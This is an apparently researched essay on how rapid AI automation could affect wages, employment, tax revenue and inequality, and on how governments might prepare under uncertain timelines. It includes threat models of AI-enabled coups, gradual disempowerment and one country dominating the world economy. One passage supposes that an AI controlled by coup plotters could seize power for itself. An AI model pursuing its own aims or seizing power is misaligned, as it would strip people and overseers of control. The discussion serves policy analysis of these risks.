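The speed of automation changes the final result when some tasks always remain for people. The next table uses Korinek and Suh's formulas for this case, with their values for saving and productivity.

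| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 18% or more | none, after a collapse |

Faster automation is good for wages as long as businesses automate no more than 9% of their remaining tasks a year. Above that rate, capital cannot keep up, and at 18% workers lose all the long-run gains. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American business has automated about 1.7% of its remaining tasks a year, well below both rates. But the 18% limit assumes that each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year. If it produces a third of a unit, which is roughly today's figure, the limit falls to about 9.5%.

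In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large group of tasks, such as office work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when there is enough capital to make labour scarce again. By then, someone who was 57 when wages collapsed would be near retirement.

The model leaves out much of the harm a fast transition would do. It assumes that workers switch tasks instantly, so it has no unemployment. It also assumes that a single typical household owns all the capital and does all the work, so it leaves out people who are poor because they own no shares. Both omissions make the 5-year case look easier to live through than it would be.

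### Work that might stay human

Some economists argue that comparative advantage will always leave people with work. Even if machines are better at everything, both sides gain when people specialise in the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, accepts this but points out that it does not keep wages above any particular level. Horses still have a comparative advantage in some tasks, but the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value.

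He expects the obstacles to AI adoption, such as unwritten knowledge and legal requirements, to keep people employed for a while. He thinks professionals may become a "human veneer", passing on an AI's advice unchanged because their own changes would often make it worse. Demand for some other human work could last longer. People may want a therapist who has really suffered, an athlete they can identify with, or a priest they believe has a soul, and someone has to judge whether AI systems behave as people want.

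Korinek and Suh find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after full automation becomes technically possible. By the calculation above, if people still did 5% of tasks, wages would return to their starting level once capital had grown about sevenfold, which takes 11 years at 18% a year. If people did only 1%, capital would have to grow 36-fold, which takes 20 years. Nearly everyone with a job would then have to work in this small part of the economy, and many would lack the skills for it, such as former accountants who had to become therapists. When Korinek and Suh allow for differences in skill, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more while automation reduces the value of most workers' labor.

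### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues' model, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, covers only the years to 2030 but includes unemployment. It distinguishes a task, such as reviewing contracts, from an instance of it, such as reviewing one contract. AI spreads instance by instance, either doing the work alone or helping a worker. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of American workers. People who lose these jobs must look for new ones, increasingly in unfamiliar occupations.

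| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
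| Yearly growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, while electricians and care workers earn a third more than they would without AI because their work has become the bottleneck. Labour's share of income falls by a quarter and output rises by a third, so total pay is about the same as without AI. Nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises by 81%.

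These losses depend on how quickly wages adjust. If wages for cognitive work could fall freely, they would drop by 42% and unemployment in these occupations would be 2.6%. If they hardly moved, unemployment would reach 24%. If the supply of capital responds weakly to higher returns, average wages end up 9% lower than they would be without AI, instead of 10% higher.

Less capable AI could be worse for workers as a group. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's disruption and a weak supply of capital. Output is 7.2% higher than without AI, but total pay falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of output. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take 84% of the output gain.

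The scenarios follow from chosen inputs, and the paper gives them no probabilities. They leave out robots, recessions, financial crises and the chance that people who lose their jobs spend less, causing others to lose theirs. The model assumes that people who change occupations immediately earn the normal wage in their new one, which overstates how well they do. It allows AI to speed up research only a little, which limits the gains, but it raises them by using a higher elasticity between tasks (0.5) than Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model (0.3).

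According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some outside reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. Some saw the extreme scenario as only a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data. Anthropic sells AI, and forecasting that its product could transform the economy within four years may help its sales. The equations are public and anyone can change the inputs, which gives some protection against bias, but the starting figure for how much work AI affects comes from usage of Anthropic's own Claude models.

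The Institute also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose typical answers imply something close to the substantial scenario. Cognitive workers' answers about a list of tasks implied that AI would be able to do about 71% of cognitive work by 2030, but the typical worker expected it to cover only 27% of their own hours. People who expect AI to replace mainly other people's jobs are unlikely to retrain before they have to.

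### What has happened to employment so far

The clearest sign of damage is among young workers. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, while older workers saw little effect. In an August 2026 update, the same economists put young workers' employment in these jobs 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement.

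Other studies make it less certain that AI is the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines among young Danish workers, but these were largely unrelated to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations in the United States had stayed broadly stable. Davis found that employment in the most exposed American sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen. One possible explanation is that firms are keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners, which would hurt young people long before it noticeably affected total employment.

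The Danish result is a good reason not to attribute the whole gap to AI. But we can infer little about 2030 from the absence of an effect on total employment. The three scenarios in Korinek and colleagues' model start from the same AI use in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so today's figures would be much the same in all three.

Economists expect a slower decline in work than the extreme scenario describes. Those surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect that, if AI progresses rapidly, the share of American adults in the labour force will fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attribute roughly half of that fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI. In the same scenario, they expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth.

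### Why revenue could fall short while output soars

Governments usually tax wages more heavily than income from capital. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) argues that when income shifts from workers to owners, the tax system therefore collects a smaller share of a growing economy just as more people need support.

Suppose a government takes 30% of wages and 15% of capital income. With today's labour share of 60%, it collects 24% of output. In the extreme scenario for 2030, it collects about 22% of a larger output, so revenue rises by 20% while output rises by 32%. The extra revenue equals 4.8% of what output would have been without AI, but replacing cognitive workers' lost pay would cost 11.6% of that amount. Korinek and colleagues put this cost at about 9% of output in the scenario, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare cost together. To cover the shortfall, the government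 in this example would have to raise its tax on capital income from 15% to about 24%.

Total tax revenue could fall. In Korinek and Suh's model, with no new investment, wages fall by 64% while output rises by 31%. If tax rates stay the same, revenue drops by 7%. Replacing all the lost pay would take 39% of capital income in the first year, which would still leave capital owners with almost twice as much as they had before. If output then grew by 18% a year and the tax did not slow that growth, the same payment would take about 6% of capital income ten years later.

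Korinek writes that a "small sliver" of the rising output would be enough to compensate workers. That is right for the later years of the boom, but in the first few years the necessary tax is enormous and legislatures have had the least time to pass it. Governments could borrow to cover the cost of compensation in those years, though Anthropic notes that the United States may already have large deficits when the transition begins. Lenders might also want much higher interest rates if they expected such growth.

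### Taxing capital, consumption or computing

The base of a tax on capital income grows as labour's share of income shrinks, but the tax can slow growth because fast growth depends on reinvesting that income. In Korinek and Suh's model, a permanent 10% tax on the return to capital after depreciation would lower long-run growth from 18% to 16% a year. After twenty years, output would be about a third smaller than without the tax but still more than twenty times its starting level. High rates are also difficult for one government to sustain because investors can move their money to another country. Karger and colleagues cite Abbott and Bogenschneider's argument that many tax systems now encourage too much automation because firms can deduct the cost of machines while governments tax labour. Taxing the two equally would remove that incentive.

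A consumption tax falls on spending whatever the source of the money, and it does not penalise reinvestment. But in Korinek and Suh's model, an economy growing this fast reinvests more than half its output, so the tax base is only about 44% of output. Unemployed people would also pay the tax when they bought food, unless the government refunded them.

Anthropic also lists levies on AI use, measured by computing power, revenue or tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process). Computing happens in large, visible data centres, which makes it fairly easy to tax. However, a fixed charge per token would take up a larger share of the price as AI got cheaper. A charge that started at 5% of the price would reach 50% if the price fell tenfold. A levy on revenue would avoid this problem but miss AI that companies use internally. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share but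 does not yet endorse any of these taxes.

### Whether inequality would grow without limit

In the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that once machines can fully replace workers, inequality will keep growing unless governments tax capital heavily and coordinate internationally. In the past, machines needed people to run them, so accumulating more machines raised wages and lowered returns on capital, which limited inequality. Full automation would remove this limit because machines would no longer need workers.

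In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, the gap between people who own capital and people who own none would grow without limit, since wages stand still while capital grows by 18% a year. Whether the gap also grows among owners depends on how they save and invest. If all of them earned 20% a year and reinvested the same share, a family with ten times its neighbour's wealth would always have ten times as much. If the richer family reinvested 90% of its income and the poorer one 60%, the ratio would rise from 10 to about 28 in twenty years. Rich people do tend to save more, and they can buy into private companies that small savers cannot, so it is reasonable to assume that the gap among owners would widen. It could also narrow as heirs divide, spend or lose their fortunes.

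The argument that inequality would grow without limit depends most on full automation. If some essential work always needed people and automation was slow enough, more capital would keep raising wages. Even if the argument holds, the poor would not necessarily get poorer, because a modest payment to everyone from an economy doubling every four years would soon exceed today's wages. Limitless inequality is therefore less worrying for someone who cares mainly about living standards than for someone who fears what the richest owners would do with their wealth.

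### Policies for a slow change and a fast one

Karger and colleagues asked economists and the general public about six policies. Economists favoured the narrower ones. Retraining aimed at workers affected by AI had the support of 71.8% of them, compared with 37.4% for a universal basic income and 13.7% for a job guarantee. The general public supported all three. The economists' answers fit their forecast of 2.5% growth, since most displaced workers in such an economy could find other jobs, but they are weak evidence of what economists would want if wages collapsed.

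| Policy | Slow or partial automation | Nearly full automation within a few years |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Helps if employers are hiring for the new skill | Fails once machines can do the new job too |
| Wage insurance, which tops up pay in a worse job | Makes it easier to accept new work | Helps only while there are jobs to take |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Cover a long search | Help if wages later recover |
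| Job guarantee | Keeps people attached to work | Pays people for work machines do better |
| Basic income | Spends most of its budget on people who still have jobs | Replaces wages that are not coming back |
| Shares or savings accounts for everyone | Have decades to grow | Must already be large when wages fall |

The narrower policies have an uneven record. Government retraining has had mixed results, though Anthropic cites large income gains from short courses tied to particular employers. Karger and colleagues cite research finding that an American wage-insurance programme shortened unemployment by more than three months, raised participants' total earnings by over $18,000 and paid for itself. Similar schemes in Canada and Germany did less well.

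Retraining also looks better in the extreme scenario for 2030 than in a fully automated economy. Office workers who became electricians would enter occupations where pay had risen by a third. The benefit would depend on how long those jobs lasted. Someone who began two years of retraining eight years before capable robots arrived would get six years of good pay.

A basic income of $12,000 a year for 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion, or roughly a tenth of current output. In the extreme scenario, where output reaches $44.4 trillion in 2030, it would cost 7% of output. That is less than the 9% needed to protect cognitive workers' incomes, but an unemployed lawyer would receive only a small part of her former salary. Governments could pay former salaries for a year or two while waiting to see whether work returned. Anthropic suggests moving everyone towards a common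 minimum over a longer period, because it is harder to justify paying people according to jobs that no longer exist.

Some policies, such as savings accounts, have to start early because they grow slowly. A $5,000 account that earned 6.5% a year would hold about $7,300 after six years, too little to replace a wage. Anthropic proposes starting these accounts now, while unemployment is still around 5%, along with wage insurance and training. It would extend unemployment benefits automatically if unemployment reached about 10%, and consider a basic income or a public investment fund if unemployment passed its historical peaks.

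If unemployment is the main trigger for payments, workers could lose much of their pay without receiving any support. In the version of Korinek and colleagues' model where wages adjust freely, cognitive workers lose 42% of their pay, but overall unemployment is only 3.1%, below its normal level. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages, labour-force participation and the labour share. Starting payments when any of these fell sharply would be safer than waiting for unemployment to reach 10%.

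Governments could also slow automation itself. Korinek and Suh find that this can benefit workers considerably but gives up a growing fraction of output. Anthropic says it would support rules that manage the pace of displacement at around 10% unemployment, provided they applied to every firm, because a company that slowed down alone would lose its customers to competitors. Such rules would also protect established AI companies if new entrants found them harder to meet. Slowing automation makes most sense where it gives investment time to catch up or workers time to retire. Where machines will soon do everything, it postpones the fall in wages, and the delay is useful mainly if governments use it to set up the taxes and payments that will replace wages.

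## Governments, power and planning for an uncertain date

The economy usually changes little in the three years a government might need to design and pass a new tax. Output rises by 9% in that time at 3% growth, but it more than doubles at 30% growth and rises eightfold if it doubles every year. Courts can be even slower than legislation, because they normally wait until someone has suffered a loss and sued. Treaties are hard to revise because they need the consent of every country that joins. The last major agreement on outer space has hardly changed in nearly 60 years.

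### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine that all the discoveries and technologies of 1925–2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have taken place in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

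In this version, events move ten times faster, and the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days in 1962, is over in 31 hours. President Kennedy's advisers took about five days to settle on a naval blockade instead of the air strike that many had first favoured. Here they have 12 hours. Kennedy gets 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. On a Soviet submarine, Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

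If people also thought and talked ten times faster, they could do as much in 31 hours as they now do in 13 days. The danger comes from technology speeding up while human thought stays at the same speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the past century at its normal pace with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Fixed schedules also make governments slow to respond to change. The US Food and Drug Administration must give 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings, and it held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. If technology moved ten times faster, 15 days would bring as much change as five months do now, and a four-year presidential term would bring as much as forty years do.

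Governments can act quickly in an emergency. In March 2020 the US Congress passed about $2 trillion of relief within two weeks of the president's declaration of a national emergency. But the government distributed much of that money using existing tax records and unemployment offices, which nobody could have built in two weeks.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. A tenfold speed-up across all technology is doubtful, because experiments and construction take time. But even at three times today's pace, a president would face twelve years' worth of change in a four-year term.

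### Problems that can wait for better AI

One answer is to let advanced AI solve the problems it creates. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some of those problems. If AI will soon be far better at finding drugs, extra effort to find them by hand is useful only until that AI arrives. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later.

Leaving a problem for more capable AI to solve doesn't work if the problem arrives before that AI does. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to take over a government, and would then control the more capable AI that came afterwards.

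Waiting also fails if the chance to act disappears. As long as nobody knows whether the United States or China will lead, both could gain by promising to share power and resources. A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is the same on average as a 20% chance of having everything, but most governments would prefer the guaranteed share. Once one country is clearly ahead, it no longer has this reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making these promises credible would be very hard.

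Leaders' ability to use good AI advice when it exists also depends on some preparation. Civil servants who do sensitive work in the United States and Britain cannot easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Changing purchasing rules and training staff takes time, and both would be useful even if AI improved slowly.

### Seizing power without followers

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group take over a country.

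1. Nobody can take or hold a country alone. A coup needs soldiers, and its leaders then need police, officials and people to run the economy.
2. Those people can refuse orders, warn others or stop work.
3. AI and robots could eventually do their jobs and obey whoever controls the machines.
4. A few people, such as the heads of a government or an AI company, could gain that control.
5. A small group could therefore seize power and keep it without wide support.

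The more helpers a plot has, the harder it is to keep secret. If each person has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, a plot of 20 people stays secret 82% of the time, while a plot of 1,000 stays secret about once in 23,000 attempts.

The third premise may come true years after AI can do office work, because police and soldiers do physical jobs. However, plotters might not have to replace all of them, because a small loyal force could do the work of a large one if it used AI to watch the population and predict protests.

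The best objection is to the fourth premise. If several companies and public bodies have similar AI, opponents of a coup can use theirs to detect and resist it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. These measures protect a country better against a rogue company than against its own head of government, who already commands the army and would only need to replace the soldiers who might refuse orders.

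A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* raises a different difficulty, which is that the plotters would have to trust the AI. They could not easily use people to keep it under control while it seized power for them. If it had aims of its own, it could take power for itself, a risk that might make a careful plotter hesitate but does little to reassure everyone else.

### Losing influence without a coup

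In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody tries to take it from them.

1. Governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well, but they do not do so automatically.
2. People influence them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because these institutions need their work, taxes and military service.
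3. If AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losses spread from one area to another. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its growing profits on lobbying against rules that protect them.
6. If all these institutions drift in the same direction, people may end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

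The decline could be hard to notice, because people might be getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people live well on dividends or public payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces.

Their closest real example is the "rentier state", whose government lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Such a government needs its citizens' taxes less, so it has less reason to listen to them. AI could push other countries in that direction. In the earlier example of a government that taxes wages at twice the rate of capital income, wage taxes supply 75% of revenue today, but would supply 62% in the extreme scenario for 2030 and almost nothing under full automation.

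Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners also complicate the argument, because they do little paid work but have plenty of political influence in most democracies. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers and soldiers whom the state still needs. Both cases suggest that rights can outlast a government's need for labour if people have firmly secured them beforehand.

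Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the most serious general objection. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people would notice, form movements and fight over how AI is used, so the trend could split, reverse or end in a sudden break.

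Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies' growing wealth and AI surveillance to weaken it. Whether they are right may depend on when people resist, because a general strike loses its power once the economy no longer needs workers. If automation takes forty years, people have several elections and many strikes in which to secure their rights, but if it takes five, they may have only one election.

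### Whether an early lead would last

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers whether a country could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. The argument assumes that growth keeps accelerating as output rises, that each country's growth depends on its own output, and that other countries cannot quickly copy the leader's technology.

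Under hyperbolic growth, a small head start can become an enormous lead in output. Suppose two equal countries follow the same hyperbolic curve, with B equal to 1, but one is a year ahead. Output is proportional to one divided by the years left until the blow-up date. When the leader has ten years left, its output is 10% larger than the follower's. With one year left it is twice as large, and with one month left it is 13 times as large. If both countries grew at a steady 3% instead, the leader would always be 3% ahead.

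Trade undermines the second assumption, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could outgrow it by trading with one another. Davidson concludes that the leader would need more than half of world output, alone or with allies. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

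A country that cut off the rest of the world would lose a lot of output, since no country can make every part an advanced chip factory needs. Davidson considers a case in which output temporarily falls to a third of its previous level. If the economy then doubled every year, output would recover in about 19 months, so an ambitious government might accept the loss.

Davidson finds the objection to the third assumption the most convincing. Inventing something is harder than copying it, and companies in the leading country would want to sell their products everywhere. American AI might teach workers in Germany to build advanced robots in German factories, which would leave the robots on German soil. He tentatively concludes that a country could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

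In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a critic argued that people copy technology at human speed. If the leader progressed 100 times as fast as normal, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and any copy would be obsolete before it was finished. Someone replied that followers would have AI to help them copy, but conceded that AI six months behind the leader's might be too weak.

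The critic's case depends on factories changing almost as quickly as software. If physical output doubled once a year, a six-month lead would make the leader's economy only 41% larger than an otherwise equal rival's. The rival could obtain similar AI long before the leader finished rebuilding its industry. Speed alone therefore seems unlikely to produce a permanent lead, but one seems much more likely if the leader also restricts exports of chips and AI, as the United States has begun to do.

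### Acting on a range of dates

Governments have to decide how much to prepare for these dangers without knowing when they might arise. Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that governments should plan for the whole range of believable dates. His 80% range for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years away.

A single date is a poor guide even for people who expect AI early. Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms, which gave a 28% chance that AI would arrive in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% in all later terms. Under this forecast, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

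Ord warns politicians against choosing the date they prefer from the range. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because the volcano will probably stay quiet. Ord also thinks politicians can't wait for experts to agree, since the uncertainty will probably last until the change has begun.

He recommends giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. But he defends slow projects too. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much influence, and he sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Plans for later dates should rely less on today's circumstances, since by 2035 different companies may lead the industry and unemployment may already be high.

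### Which measures pay off

Suppose a government estimates a 25% chance of a sharp break in growth by 2035, a 50% chance of one between then and 2100, and a 25% chance of none this century. If the 50% is spread evenly over those years, the median date is about 2067. The costs and benefits below are invented and use the same units.

| Measure | Cost | Benefit if break by 2035 | Benefit if break in 2036–2100 | Benefit if none by 2100 | Average gain after cost |
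|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system that can pay every adult within days | 1 | 10 | 4 | 2 | +4 |
| Emergency laws for the early 2030s, drafted now | 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Moving office workers to other jobs before AI replaces them | 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| New medical schools | 4 | 0 | 5 | 12 | +1.5 |

The payment system is worth having in every case, because it also helps in recessions and pandemics. A government that planned only for 2067 would reject the draft laws, even though they are cheap and could be very useful, while one that planned only for 2035 would cancel the medical schools and move the office workers.

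If the chance of an early break is 25%, a measure that helps only in that case is worthwhile only if its benefit would be more than four times its cost. Moving the workers would bring a benefit of only three times its cost, so it makes sense only if the chance is above a third. The government could still plan the programme now and start it if the evidence changed.

### The cost of a false alarm

In three cases out of four, no break has occurred by 2035. Little has then been wasted on drafting the laws, but holding back automation would have cost far more. If it lowered growth from 3% to 2.5% for ten years, output would be almost 5% smaller at the end, and the total loss over the decade would be about a third of a year's output.

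Predictions can also do harm by changing what people do. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social break that people cause because they expect a technological one. Kulveit and colleagues note that firms and workers may stop investing in skills that they expect machines to replace, which makes society more dependent on the machines.

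If people stop training for work that machines are expected to take over, and the machines arrive late, there will be a shortage of skilled workers. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because he expected AI to outperform them within five years or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists, and it takes more than a decade to train one.

False alarms also make the next warning less believable. Ord expects some of this when 2027 passes, because many people took the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. In the example above, reaching 2035 without a break would be only weak evidence against the original forecast, which gave that outcome a 75% chance. The chance of a break by 2100 would fall only from 75% to 67%, so a government that scrapped all its preparations in 2036 would be making a serious mistake.

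### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a statement calling for preparation. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later, the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories, Axios reported in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

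In the four-sentence text, the signatories write that AI may become "radically more powerful" over the next ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time. They mention large-scale job losses and big gains in living standards as possible results. They conclude that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these changes and build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

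The signatories include Daron Acemoglu, Paul Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz, Ben Bernanke, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Google's Jeff Dean. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* notes that the text contains no specific policies or timelines and uses conditional language throughout.

That vagueness probably explains why so many people could sign. Someone can accept every sentence whether they give a rapid transformation a 10% chance or a 90% chance. Acemoglu can sign without giving up his very low estimate of what AI will add to productivity. The signatures are good evidence that leading economists now consider the possibility worth preparing for, but they don't show when those economists expect it. They also don't help a finance minister choose between the measures in the table.

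### The case for waiting for evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, favor making society more resilient to many kinds of shock and gathering better evidence before taking drastic steps. Strong hospitals, secure computer networks and reliable unemployment benefits are useful however AI develops, while a plan for one kind of disruption may be useless if a different kind occurs.

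Poor measurement strengthens their case. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the investment economist Torsten Slok compared five measures of how exposed jobs are to AI. The measures differed most for the jobs that people worry about most, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing. A government that began moving workers out of threatened occupations now could easily choose the wrong occupations.

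Detailed plans can go wrong in other ways. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China jointly limit computing power and slow algorithmic progress. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, reports two criticisms. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind thinks a multi-year plan with central control over research leaves too little room for experiment. Davidson fears that if the agreement collapsed after holding back algorithms while the number of computers grew, any later intelligence explosion would be much faster.

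Governments could take a middle course. Karen Dynan and colleagues, in work that Windfall Trust summarises, recommend "no regret" policies that governments can expand later, such as a modernised American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. By Anthropic's own count, AI already leads about a quarter of the company's research, so a similar threshold could be close. But AI could pass that threshold while the rest of the economy still looked normal, and governments would need independent measurements before acting on it.

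Waiting is sensible when the warning leaves enough time to respond. If adoption takes decades, a three-year delay in passing a law does little damage. In the earlier takeoff example, a government that started drafting a law when growth reached 20% would have only about two years and would finish too late.

Resilience and patience also work better for lost income than for lost power. A government can compensate people late for a fall in wages, though they will suffer in the meantime. Limits on who may command automated police and soldiers need to be in place before anyone gains control of such forces, because whoever controls them can block the law. Adopting these limits early would have little downside, and they would still be useful if the break never came.
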